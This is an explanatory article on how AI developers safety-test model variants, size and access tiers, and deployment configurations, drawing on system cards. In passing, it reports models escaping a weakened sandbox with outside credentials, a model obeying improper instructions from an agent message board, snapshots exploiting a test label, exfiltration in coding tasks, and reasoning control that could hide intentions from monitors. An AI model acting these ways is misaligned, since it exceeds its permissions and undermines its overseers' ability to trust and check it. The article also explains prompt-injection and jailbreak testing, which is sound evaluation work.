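# Safety testing of AI models across variants, tiers and deployment configurations before release

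## Models, variants, tiers and configurations

Before releasing a large language model, developers test whether it helps people who ask for weapons or malware, whether an outsider can make it act against its user, and whether it stays within the permissions its user has set. Much of this safety testing relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases that produce a score. The score describes the system the testers ran, but a product name such as GPT-6 or Claude Fable covers many systems. The provider offers the model in several sizes, through several apps and at several permission levels, and other companies build their own products on it. Providers test some of these systems and use the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

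AI companies report the tests in a system card, a document published alongside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects from biological weapons to the model's skill at reading charts. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and brought in outside testers for some. Companies can also revise a card after release. OpenAI first published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. It later corrected several health scores because it had run the tests with a wrong setting, and it added appendices for further products. System cards are the most detailed public evidence on how companies test their models, but the companies that write them also sell the models.

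### One request, from the screen to the answer

A language model uses a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, to turn input text into output text. The developer adjusts the weights during training and saves copies, called snapshots, along the way. Outside testers do not always get the same snapshot as customers. The blogger thezvi relays in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

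A system administrator might paste some of her company's web-server code into a chat window and ask whether it has a security hole and how an attacker would exploit it. Her purpose is innocent, but a criminal could send the same message.

The chat app is the surface, the product through which she reaches the model. She could also have used a coding tool or written a program that sends the request through the API, the programming interface for developers. The surface matters because it usually comes with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider or developer places before the user's message. The system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, includes safety instructions. A developer who uses the API may write different ones or none.

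The administrator may then choose a model from a menu, which usually offers size tiers. A size tier is a model's place in a family ordered by capability and price. Models in different size tiers are variants, meaning versions with their own weights. Specialised models and compressed copies are also variants. The administrator may also be able to set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model computes before it answers.

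Before she sees a reply, the exchange may be inspected by a safeguard classifier, a separate system that looks for risky content and blocks or reroutes it. How strictly it treats her depends on her access tier, the level of permission attached to her account. Anthropic lets users at every access level use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, so the first half of her question should go through. The second half is less certain, because Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* lists exploit generation among the tasks that the safeguards on the newer Fable 5.2 block. When they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers as the fallback model.

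If the app can run code or search the web, it has another layer, called the harness. This software gives the model tools, memory and rules for acting, and feeds the results of each action back to it. A model in a harness may act dozens of times before it replies. Each web page or file it opens becomes part of its input, including any instructions a stranger has hidden there. OpenAI's dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, for example, differ from the chat app mainly in their harness.

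A configuration consists of the weights, system prompt, reasoning effort, tools, harness and safeguards. Changing any of them could change the administrator's answer to the same question, and could also change a test score. In the benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the columns are labelled by model, but each score comes from a particular configuration. Scores for the company's general-access models come from runs with safeguards on and at the highest available effort, unless a note beside the number gives another setting. Several scores have such notes. Some scores for Claude Opus 5.5 come from runs without safeguards, and one score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from a run at medium effort.

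### Two patterns of release

OpenAI sells several models with different weights under the GPT-6 name. It released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly available model at the time, on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it added GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost alternative, and GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three to run. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for all three but assessed their dangers separately. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, while Sol and Luna reached High, one level lower. In a test of breaking out of sealed-off software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, and Sol and Luna succeeded on one each. OpenAI therefore gave Sol and Luna the safeguards it had used for their predecessors and kept its strengthened set for Astra.

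Anthropic sells the same model weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and direct access to it requires vetting. Anthropic repeated this arrangement with version 5.2 on 9 November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two products as "the same underlying model". Fable and Mythos are therefore access tiers, whereas Astra, Sol and Luna are size tiers.

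The division between Fable and Mythos is not strict. Any business with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Mythos without going through the vetting programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. The product's narrow range of uses partly substitutes for vetting. Most providers also combine tiers based on size with tiers based on access. OpenAI runs trusted-access programmes for security and biology researchers on top of its size tiers, and Anthropic sells the Opus and Sonnet models alongside Fable and Mythos.

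If two models have different weights, refusal behavior that one learned may be weaker or absent in the other, and only testing will reveal this. If they share the same weights, any real difference has to come from the components around them, which the provider can list. That difference may be small. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work done through the command line, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Either rerouted requests or chance could account for a gap of that size.

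### What a safety benchmark measures

A safety benchmark has a fixed set of prompts or tasks, a grader that judges each response, and a rate that sums up the judgements. The grader may be a person, another language model, or a program that checks for a specific event, such as a file leaving the computer.

Anthropic's basic test of harmful requests is typical. It uses single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the response did not assist the harm. This rate depends on what the grader counts as assistance, and Anthropic's standard is conservative. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grading counts many such answers as failures because of the procedural detail, even where the model discouraged drug use.

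A second set of prompts covers the same areas with requests that sound sensitive but deserve an answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model declines. Neither rate is very informative without the other, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate but would be useless. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores against attack may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

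Real cases are seldom so extreme, but improving one rate often worsens the other. Through the API and without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% and an over-refusal rate of zero. On claude.ai, with its system prompt, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. Harmful answers fell from about one in 19 to about one in 200, and most people would accept the small rise in over-refusal for that. The trade-off was more even in tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which OpenAI reports in its card. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

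Attack success rate applies when someone is trying to defeat the model. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, hoping an agent will read and obey it. Testers can count successes per attempt or per scenario, and the two rates can differ widely. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that with the model's reasoning on and no extra defences, 0.3% of attempts succeeded, or about 24 in 8,000. The attacker succeeded at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios, or 17.5%.

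If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.3% and k at 200, this is about 45%, or 18 scenarios out of 40. The attacker broke only seven, so the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios. A per-attempt rate does not show this concentration, and it understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI often reports the complement, a defender success rate, for which higher is better.

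### What a model can do and what it will do

Dangerous capability tests measure what a model is able to do, for example whether it could help a novice make a known pathogen or break into a well-defended network. Behaviour tests measure what the model will do when someone asks or an opportunity arises, including whether it refuses, is honest and stays within its permissions. The distinction determines which version of a model to test, because a refusal is a good result in a behaviour test but interferes with measuring capability.

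OpenAI asked Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to produce a biological threat, and set 80% (48 correct answers) as the level of concern. Astra scored 63.33% (38), but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted all such responses as correct, the score rose to 90.00% (54). The raw score is too low and the adjusted score is an upper bound, since the model would probably have got some of the 16 added questions right and others wrong had it tried. OpenAI treats the model as dangerous in this field, which seems sensible given the uncertainty.

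Another way around the problem is to test a helpful-only version, one without refusal training. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos 5.1 to test whether the model could run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. In a scenario about discouraging people from voting, its median score was 29.5 out of 32. The fully trained model refused the task. The refusal is evidence of what an ordinary user gets, while the high score is evidence of what someone might get after stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the refusal training.

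Helpful-only versions are imperfect stand-ins, though. For part of its biological testing, Anthropic used a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot, which still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Removing refusals evidently changes a model in other ways too. OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra did slightly worse than Astra at predicting how mutations affect a protein, scoring 0.35 against 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

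It makes sense to run behaviour tests on the model that customers will use, with its refusal training intact. Testers must also decide whether to leave the outer safeguards on. OpenAI runs its tests of harmful requests without them, so that a blocked request cannot hide a weakness in the model. Behaviour tests of agents often look at actions more than words. In one test described by Help Net Security, Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The test treats an escape as a failure, although a capability test would count it as a success.

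### From one configuration to the others

A provider with three models, four effort settings, three surfaces and two access tiers already has 72 configurations, before any outside developer has written a system prompt. The provider has to infer how untested configurations behave from the ones it tests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ran its automated alignment assessment, a search for deception and similar misconduct, on Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that Fable 5 would be similarly well aligned, "given that they are the same underlying model". Fable 5's score was a proxy result, meaning a test of one version used as evidence about another.

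The reasoning is plausible for tendencies that reside in the weights, but weaker for anything the surrounding parts can change. Fable 5.1 had harmless response rates of 94.67% and 99.53% with the same weights, and the chat app's system prompt was enough to cause the difference. Anyone who relies on a safety benchmark therefore needs to know how far a result on one configuration holds for the others, and which differences between configurations are large enough to require a new test.

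## Choosing which versions to test

Safety tests take a lot of computing power or expert time to repeat. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. That estimate excludes the computing used by the models attacking Astra. When OpenAI had Astra try to break into a real web browser, security experts supervised a run that took 29 hours to produce its first success.

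Providers therefore use four approaches, often several for the same release. They can test every version, which requires no assumption about how the versions resemble one another. They can test the most capable or least restricted version and treat its result as an upper bound, assuming that reducing capability or adding safeguards never increases the danger. They can use a close relative as a proxy, assuming that the differences between the two versions do not affect the result. Or they can skip a test for a version that scored below one they have already cleared, assuming that it would also score lower on the skipped test.

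None of these assumptions has to hold exactly. An untested version could differ noticeably from a related tested one and still stay below the level of concern if the tested version scores well below it, but a small difference could be enough to reach that level if the tested version is already close.

### Testing the least restricted version

Anthropic chose between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 for each test, and its card states which one it used. It tested Mythos 5.1 without safeguards to measure what the model could do, and Fable 5.1 with safeguards to measure what the general public would get. It therefore based its assessment of catastrophic risks on Mythos 5.1 and searched for severe jailbreaks in Fable 5.1.

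This bound on capability is about as secure as such arguments get, because the two products have the same weights and a classifier that blocks an answer cannot give the model knowledge it lacks. Even vetted customers get some safeguards, though relaxed ones, so the tested configuration was also less restricted than anything on sale. However, a test of Mythos cannot show whether Fable's classifiers work. That requires testing the full system with its safeguards in place.

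Anthropic seems to have kept this practice for version 5.2. The opening section of the 5.1 card contains the rule for choosing a configuration, and thezvi found no meaningful differences between the opening section of the 5.2 card and those of earlier cards. Anthropic also disabled safeguards to compare models. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. With safeguards on, the Opus score would have reflected both its skill at finding bugs and how often its requests were blocked.

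Switching off the classifiers does not remove trained refusals, so developers also test helpful-only versions. OpenAI used one for most of its newest biology tests on Astra. It did worse than Astra on protein mutations, but slightly better at predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals (0.45 against Astra's 0.42) and which mutations would appear in bacterial viruses over 30 days (an error score of 12.58 against 13.13). OpenAI then compared whichever result was closer to the danger threshold with that threshold. This is a sensible precaution when neither version reliably scores higher, although it means running the tests twice.

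In its outside tests of Astra, SecureBio used both a pre-release version that could still refuse and a helpful-only version. It ran its virology questions on the version that could refuse, which correctly answered 57.8% of the questions it did not refuse. This figure is too high if the model mostly refused questions it would have got wrong, and too low if it mostly refused ones it knew. For a harder task, rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, SecureBio used the helpful-only version, which reached 83% of the published performance.

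A bound is less reliable when the two models have different weights. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model causes harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The second finding is necessary because a model with different weights could be less capable and still behave worse.

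Clearing a model by comparison with a reference model also depends on the earlier judgement still holding. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, from very low, because disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A provider that revises its view of a reference model has reason to reassess every model it cleared by comparison.

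### The exemption for GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI's biology tests have two levels. The High level covers a novice who wants to make a known pathogen, and the Critical level covers an expert who wants to make a new one. OpenAI ran the High-level tests on both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the Critical-level tests only on GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI said the Critical-level tests were unnecessary for Luna because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test, and GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached any Critical threshold.

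The scores of the three models that took the Critical-level tests give some idea of how reliable this inference is. For Astra, the last two rows give the helpful-only results.

| Critical-level test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether altered virus shells package properly | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Predicting the effect of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
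| Predicting coronavirus entry into mammalian cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Predicting mutations in bacterial viruses and their hosts' plasmids (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model, did better than Astra on two of the four tests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the last. A model's rank on one set of biology questions therefore does not reliably predict its rank on another.

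The exemption is still probably right, because none of the models is very close to a threshold. The narrowest gap is on the virus-shell test, where GPT-5.6 Sol fell 0.071 short. The three models' scores on that test are within 0.006 of each other, so Luna would have needed to beat GPT-5.6 Sol by nearly twelve times that spread to reach the threshold. This margin is a better argument for the exemption than the ranking OpenAI cites, though the thresholds are provisional and OpenAI expects to change them.

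Refusals are a more serious problem for the ranking. On the High-level test of hands-on knowledge, Luna, OpenAI's smallest model, scored 69.2%, while Astra, its most capable, scored 63.33% before OpenAI adjusted for refusals. OpenAI's table gives only a single, unadjusted figure for Luna on each test, although Luna may be especially prone to refuse. A provider that wants to exempt a model for scoring low should first check that the model attempted the questions.

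OpenAI also left Luna out of its tests of chain-of-thought controllability, which measure how well a model can follow instructions about its own written reasoning. A model that does this well may be better at hiding its intentions from a monitor that reads the reasoning. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 16.1% of cases, GPT-6 Sol in 23.2% and Astra in 60.9%. Luna would probably score low, since Astra, the most capable model, scored so much higher than the others. OpenAI's only stated reason for the omission is that it did the same in previous cards.

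### Less capable is not always better behaved

The assumption that a smaller model is no more dangerous than a larger one often holds for capability. OpenAI asked the three GPT-6 models to write working exploits for browser-engine flaws that first became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of cases, Sol in at most 5.5%, and Luna in none. Testing only Astra would therefore have given a correct upper limit for the other two.

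The same reasoning fails in another of OpenAI's tests. While completing a browsing task, the models could come across a message board where other AI agents seemed to be talking. Messages on the board urged them to do improper things, such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. Among the runs in which a model found the board, Astra took the specified unauthorised actions in 0%, Sol in 11% and Luna in 0%. Testing only Astra would have made the whole family look safe. Adding Luna, at the other end of the range, would not have revealed the problem, because it appeared in Sol, the middle model.

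Luna's result also needs care because the model found the board in only 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the other models. OpenAI accounted for this by excluding runs in which a model missed the board. Including them would have credited Luna with good behavior when it hadn't found the opportunity to misbehave. Weak models can look well behaved because they miss such opportunities, and a more competent later version may behave worse.

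Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 is a milder example. Anthropic says in the model's card that it does not advance the frontier set by the more capable Opus and Mythos models. It nevertheless rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk, though very low, as higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Behaviour depends on what a model has learned to do in a particular situation, and there is no obvious reason for that to track the model's price. It is safer to test the behaviour of every size separately, as OpenAI did in most of its behaviour tests on the GPT-6 family. Refusal scores also vary between sizes.

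### The dispute over Pro

OpenAI sells slower, more expensive versions of some of its models under the name Pro. People have disagreed about whether Pro versions need their own safety tests since 2025, when OpenAI released o3-pro without a separate system card. OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card, saying the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that the document is called a system card precisely because the model is not the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment was not worth the time, it should say so.

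OpenAI was more explicit in its card for GPT-5, which described the Pro version as gpt-5-thinking, its standard reasoning model, in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute (extra computation spent on several lines of reasoning at once). OpenAI called the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for that setting and reran only its biology tests, because parallel computation can raise some scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold in biology.

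In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day, but its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author criticised this in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), where SOTA means state of the art. They noticed the gap after Mahajan accidentally ran the biology benchmark LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000, and got surprisingly high scores. The two then looked for published safety results to compare with these scores and found none for GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro.

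They guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the leading model for dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons) for about two months before a competitor overtook it. They did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's classifiers would stop dangerous requests, but they complained that outsiders could not know how capable the best available system was.

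A commenter replied that Pro was probably not a new model. It seemed to use the same weights, with added software that collected several lines of reasoning and selected the best. On this view, OpenAI's tests should already establish that the underlying model is safe to release even if a malicious outsider builds software around it, so they should also cover software that OpenAI builds. The authors accepted most of this and amended the post to say that Pro was probably extra software on the Thinking model, that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, and that other people had raised the issue before. They kept their recommendations because the combined system can do more than the model alone, and because OpenAI charges much more for it and lists it as a separate model.

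A simple calculation supports them on capability. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on one attempt in ten. Ten independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 65% of the time, so software that always picked out a correct one would raise the success rate from 10% to about 65% without changing the model's weights. In practice the gain would be smaller, because attempts are not fully independent and the software would sometimes choose a wrong answer. OpenAI acknowledges this in the GPT-5.4 card, calling its capability results a lower bound and saying that other software around the model could bring out more capability.

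Refusals could change too. If a model complies with a harmful request once in a hundred attempts, ten attempts will include at least one harmful answer almost 10% of the time. The user sees that answer only if the selection step picks it over the refusals, and a test of single answers cannot show how often that happens.

How much this mattered for GPT-5.4 Pro again depends on the thresholds. With GPT-5, a higher biology score could have pushed the model over the High threshold, so OpenAI reran those tests. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI was already treating the Thinking model as High in both biology and cybersecurity, with matching safeguards in place. A somewhat better score from Pro would not have changed those safeguards unless it approached the Critical level. The proxy was therefore easier to defend for choosing safeguards than for informing the public. To estimate the difference cheaply, the commenter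 suggested putting each question to the ordinary model many times, having a model choose the best response, and comparing the scores.

OpenAI has since tested at least some heavier configurations directly. For its expert-led cybersecurity trials of Astra, it used its coding harness at the Ultra effort setting with up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the same task. For its dots agents, OpenAI relied on Astra's existing results for the model itself and added tests of what might change when the agents work for long periods without supervision. A proxy is easier to trust when the provider has considered how the two versions differ and tested those differences.

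### Early snapshots

Test results can also fail to apply to the released model because the model changed after the test. Anthropic uses final snapshots for the tests in its card unless it says otherwise. Outside testers may get other versions, including ones from before training is finished, with or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which human experts would need about 20 hours to complete. The earlier snapshot completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The later one, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, completed it in 6 of 10.

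With so few attempts, a gap at least this large in the later snapshot's favour could arise by chance up to one time in eight, even if the two snapshots were equally capable. But the later snapshot also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done. Together, the results suggest that the later snapshot was more capable, and that anyone who relied on the first round would have underestimated the model that partners received.

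METR also worked with an early version of Mythos Preview for a limited period in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Estimates in this range are unstable because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. A test this imprecise could easily hide a difference between snapshots.

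Testing early versions can still reveal flaws in a test. One of OpenAI's biology tests asked the model to pick out proteins that would bind to a target. Each question had five candidates and one right answer, but the number of right answers was meant to be hidden from the model. Some interim snapshots of Astra inferred it from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading records of the runs, and retired the test partly for this reason.

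The mismatch was reversed for Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR codenamed Model 3. The version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the model's training run finished in August or September 2026, about two months before the November release. thezvi speculates that Anthropic may have weakened the model deliberately to stay below its own threshold for how much AI speeds up its research, but offers no evidence beyond the difference between the two versions.

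Which of METR's findings apply to the released model depends on whether the version it tested was stronger or weaker. METR thought the early version was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. If METR is right, the same should be true of the weaker version that customers received. METR also judged the early version to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, but the released version's lead may be smaller. With Mythos Preview, the early snapshot was the weaker one, so its successor might complete tasks that it failed. Repeating a few of the same tasks on the final snapshot would show how large the difference is, as the AI Security Institute's second round did.

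## Comparing one benchmark across model sizes

A provider can compare the safety of several sizes of a model by running the same benchmark on each size and on the model it replaces, with the same prompts, grader and settings. It then compares the scores in each category and reads the responses that failed. A gap between two scores can come from a real difference in safety, but also from a changed setting, a strict grader or chance.

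### Keeping the test the same

For its GPT-6 card, OpenAI reran older models instead of copying their scores from earlier cards. It warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because it keeps changing its policies, graders, datasets and other measurement details.

One OpenAI test shows how much these details matter. It gives a model very difficult hacking problems and plants an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding test software. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target 48.2% of the time. The main part of the system card gives 55.4%, and the appendix, which OpenAI added after slightly updating the test, gives 59.6%. All three figures date from September 2026. Astra's rate was zero each time, so the main finding is secure. But a rival model that scored 52% would look worse than GPT-5.6 Sol by the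 launch page figure and better by either system card figure.

A model's name may not identify which version the provider ran, either. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna but kept the July versions in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. It also updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 7 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers that update and includes new jailbreak tests, so the September scores discussed below describe the models as OpenAI first released them.

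A wrong setting distorts a comparison most when it affects only one of the models. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected its HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration that affected only Astra. HealthBench is a set of tests that grade answers to medical questions from 0 to 100. The corrected scores are 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, 58.3 on the original HealthBench, 36.6 on HealthBench Hard and 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus.

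OpenAI does not list the old values in the card, but the launch page still gives Astra 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, which is probably the uncorrected score. GPT-5.6 Sol has 60.5 in both places. If 63.4 is the uncorrected score, the error was only 1.3 points, but it cut Astra's lead over Sol by almost a third, from 4.2 points to 2.9.

Matching the settings also means matching the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra on a benchmark of requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, with the separate biology classifiers switched off. The model rarely refused, whereas an early version of GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused the task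 all along, so SecureBio would have missed the regression if it had compared the old model without classifiers to the new model with them.

### The grader's instructions

When another language model grades the answers, the wording of its instructions can change the scores a great deal. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one answer from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every answer under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm: specific, actionable information that would enable the harmful behaviour in the request.

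The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the grader's instructions. Zhang deliberately varied these instructions in two ways. Half of the sets told the grader to break the answer into separate claims, and the other half asked for one overall judgement. Half of the sets also gave the grader an expert persona. Incidental wording mattered more than either choice. Across the three sets that asked for separate claims and used an expert persona, DeepSeek V3's rate still ranged from 13.3% to 33.3%.

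Using the same grader for every model only partly solves this problem, because changing the grader's instructions affects some models' scores more than others. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 both had a harmful rate of 3.9% under one set of instructions, but under another Kimi's rate was 17.7%, more than three times GPT-4.1's 5.2%. A provider that used only the first set would conclude that the two models were equally safe. Kimi presumably gave more borderline answers, which only the stricter instructions counted as harmful. The models with the highest and lowest harmful rates kept their ranks under almost any wording, so large differences in safety were fairly robust.

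The effect also depended on the subject. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the benchmark, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 percentage points across the 12 sets of instructions. The rate varied by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. This is somewhat reassuring for tests of the most serious dangers, where it is probably easier to agree on what counts as help. Zhang had no human judgements to compare with the grader's, so the study cannot show which wording of the instructions was most accurate.

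A provider comparing model sizes can use one set of grading instructions for the main result, then regrade the same answers with a second set. If the order of the models changes, the difference between them was partly due to the grader. Regrading takes little extra compute because the models do not have to answer again.

### Jailbreak refusals in the GPT-6 family

OpenAI's most detailed comparison of sizes uses a fixed collection of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other AI models wrote the prompts, following instructions to get past the defences of earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, to check that the defences work against unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers that protect the finished products.

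The scores are the percentages of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Category | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 73.8 (69.1–77.9) | 85.8 (81.8–88.9) | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) | 5.8 (3.6–8.1) |
| Biology, severe | 73.0 (68.3–77.2) | 81.3 (77.0–84.9) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) | 10.3 (7.4–13.5) |
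| Violence, moderate | 77.0 (72.5–81.0) | 89.5 (86.0–92.2) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) | 21.6 (17.6–25.7) |
| Violence, severe | 89.3 (85.7–92.0) | 90.5 (87.1–93.1) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) | 48.3 (43.2–53.3) |
| Cybersecurity | 87.5 (83.8–90.5) | 79.8 (75.4–83.5) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) | 59.0 (53.9–64.1) |

In high-risk biology, the smaller models refuse less often. The differences look larger as failure rates: Astra gave unsafe help in about one attack in 37, Sol in one in seven and Luna in roughly one in four. Although the three models were trained similarly, anyone who had tested only Astra and assumed Luna was equally resistant would have been badly wrong.

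Ordinary harmful requests would not have exposed the gap. On OpenAI's test of severe biology requests without jailbreaks, Astra and Sol both scored 0.998 out of 1 and Luna scored 0.985. All three models had learned to refuse plain requests, but the smaller models were much easier to jailbreak.

Cybersecurity is the exception, because Luna refused more attacks than Sol. An overall average would have hidden this. With each category weighted equally, the averages are about 96% for Astra, 85% for Sol and 80% for Luna, which suggests a steady decline with size. A provider that looked only at these averages might strengthen Luna against cyber attacks when Sol needed it more.

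Averages can hide changes between generations as well. OpenAI replayed tens of thousands of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol and counted misaligned actions. The share of tasks with a lower-severity flag fell from 19.67% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 14.80% with GPT-6 Sol, but flags for exfiltration (moving data out of where it belongs) became more common.

The gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in the jailbreak table are real but overstated. The attackers had practised on earlier models, so the collection contains many prompts that were likely to succeed against them, and OpenAI says it expected those models to score low for this reason. Almost any new model will look better on prompts selected for their success against an old one. The fairest comparison would use attacks developed separately against each model, with the same effort. The table also omits GPT-5.6 Luna, which GPT-6 Luna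 replaced, so it doesn't show how much the smallest size improved.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

A benchmark contains only some of the prompts that attackers might write, and another selection would have produced slightly different scores. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers drew many selections and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's rate on the full range of similar prompts.

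For a refusal rate p measured on n independent prompts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). OpenAI does not state how many prompts it used, but every percentage for GPT-6 Sol and Luna is consistent with 400 prompts per category. If Luna refused 295 of 400 high-risk biology prompts, its score would be 73.75%, and the formula would give an interval from 69.4% to 78.1%, which is nearly the same as OpenAI's.

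Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference between their scores. People often check whether the two separate intervals overlap, but this can mislead. In severe biology, Sol's interval begins at 77.0% and Luna's ends at 77.2%, so they overlap slightly. The difference between the scores is 8.3 points, with an interval from about 2.5 to 14, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The uncertainties in the two scores partly cancel in the subtraction because both scores are unlikely to be wrong by the maximum amount in opposite directions.

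The same calculation shows that Luna's 7.7-point lead over Sol in cybersecurity is probably real, with an interval from 2.6 to 12.9. Astra's 4-point lead over Luna in that category is less certain, because its interval runs from just below zero to 8.2. The table allows 15 such comparisons among the GPT-6 models, and a provider that makes many of them should correct for the greater chance of a false positive.

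The models received the same prompts, but these estimates treat the prompts as different for each model. A paired comparison can take advantage of the shared prompts by looking at those that one model refuses and the other fails. Prompts that both refuse or both fail don't help determine which model is safer.

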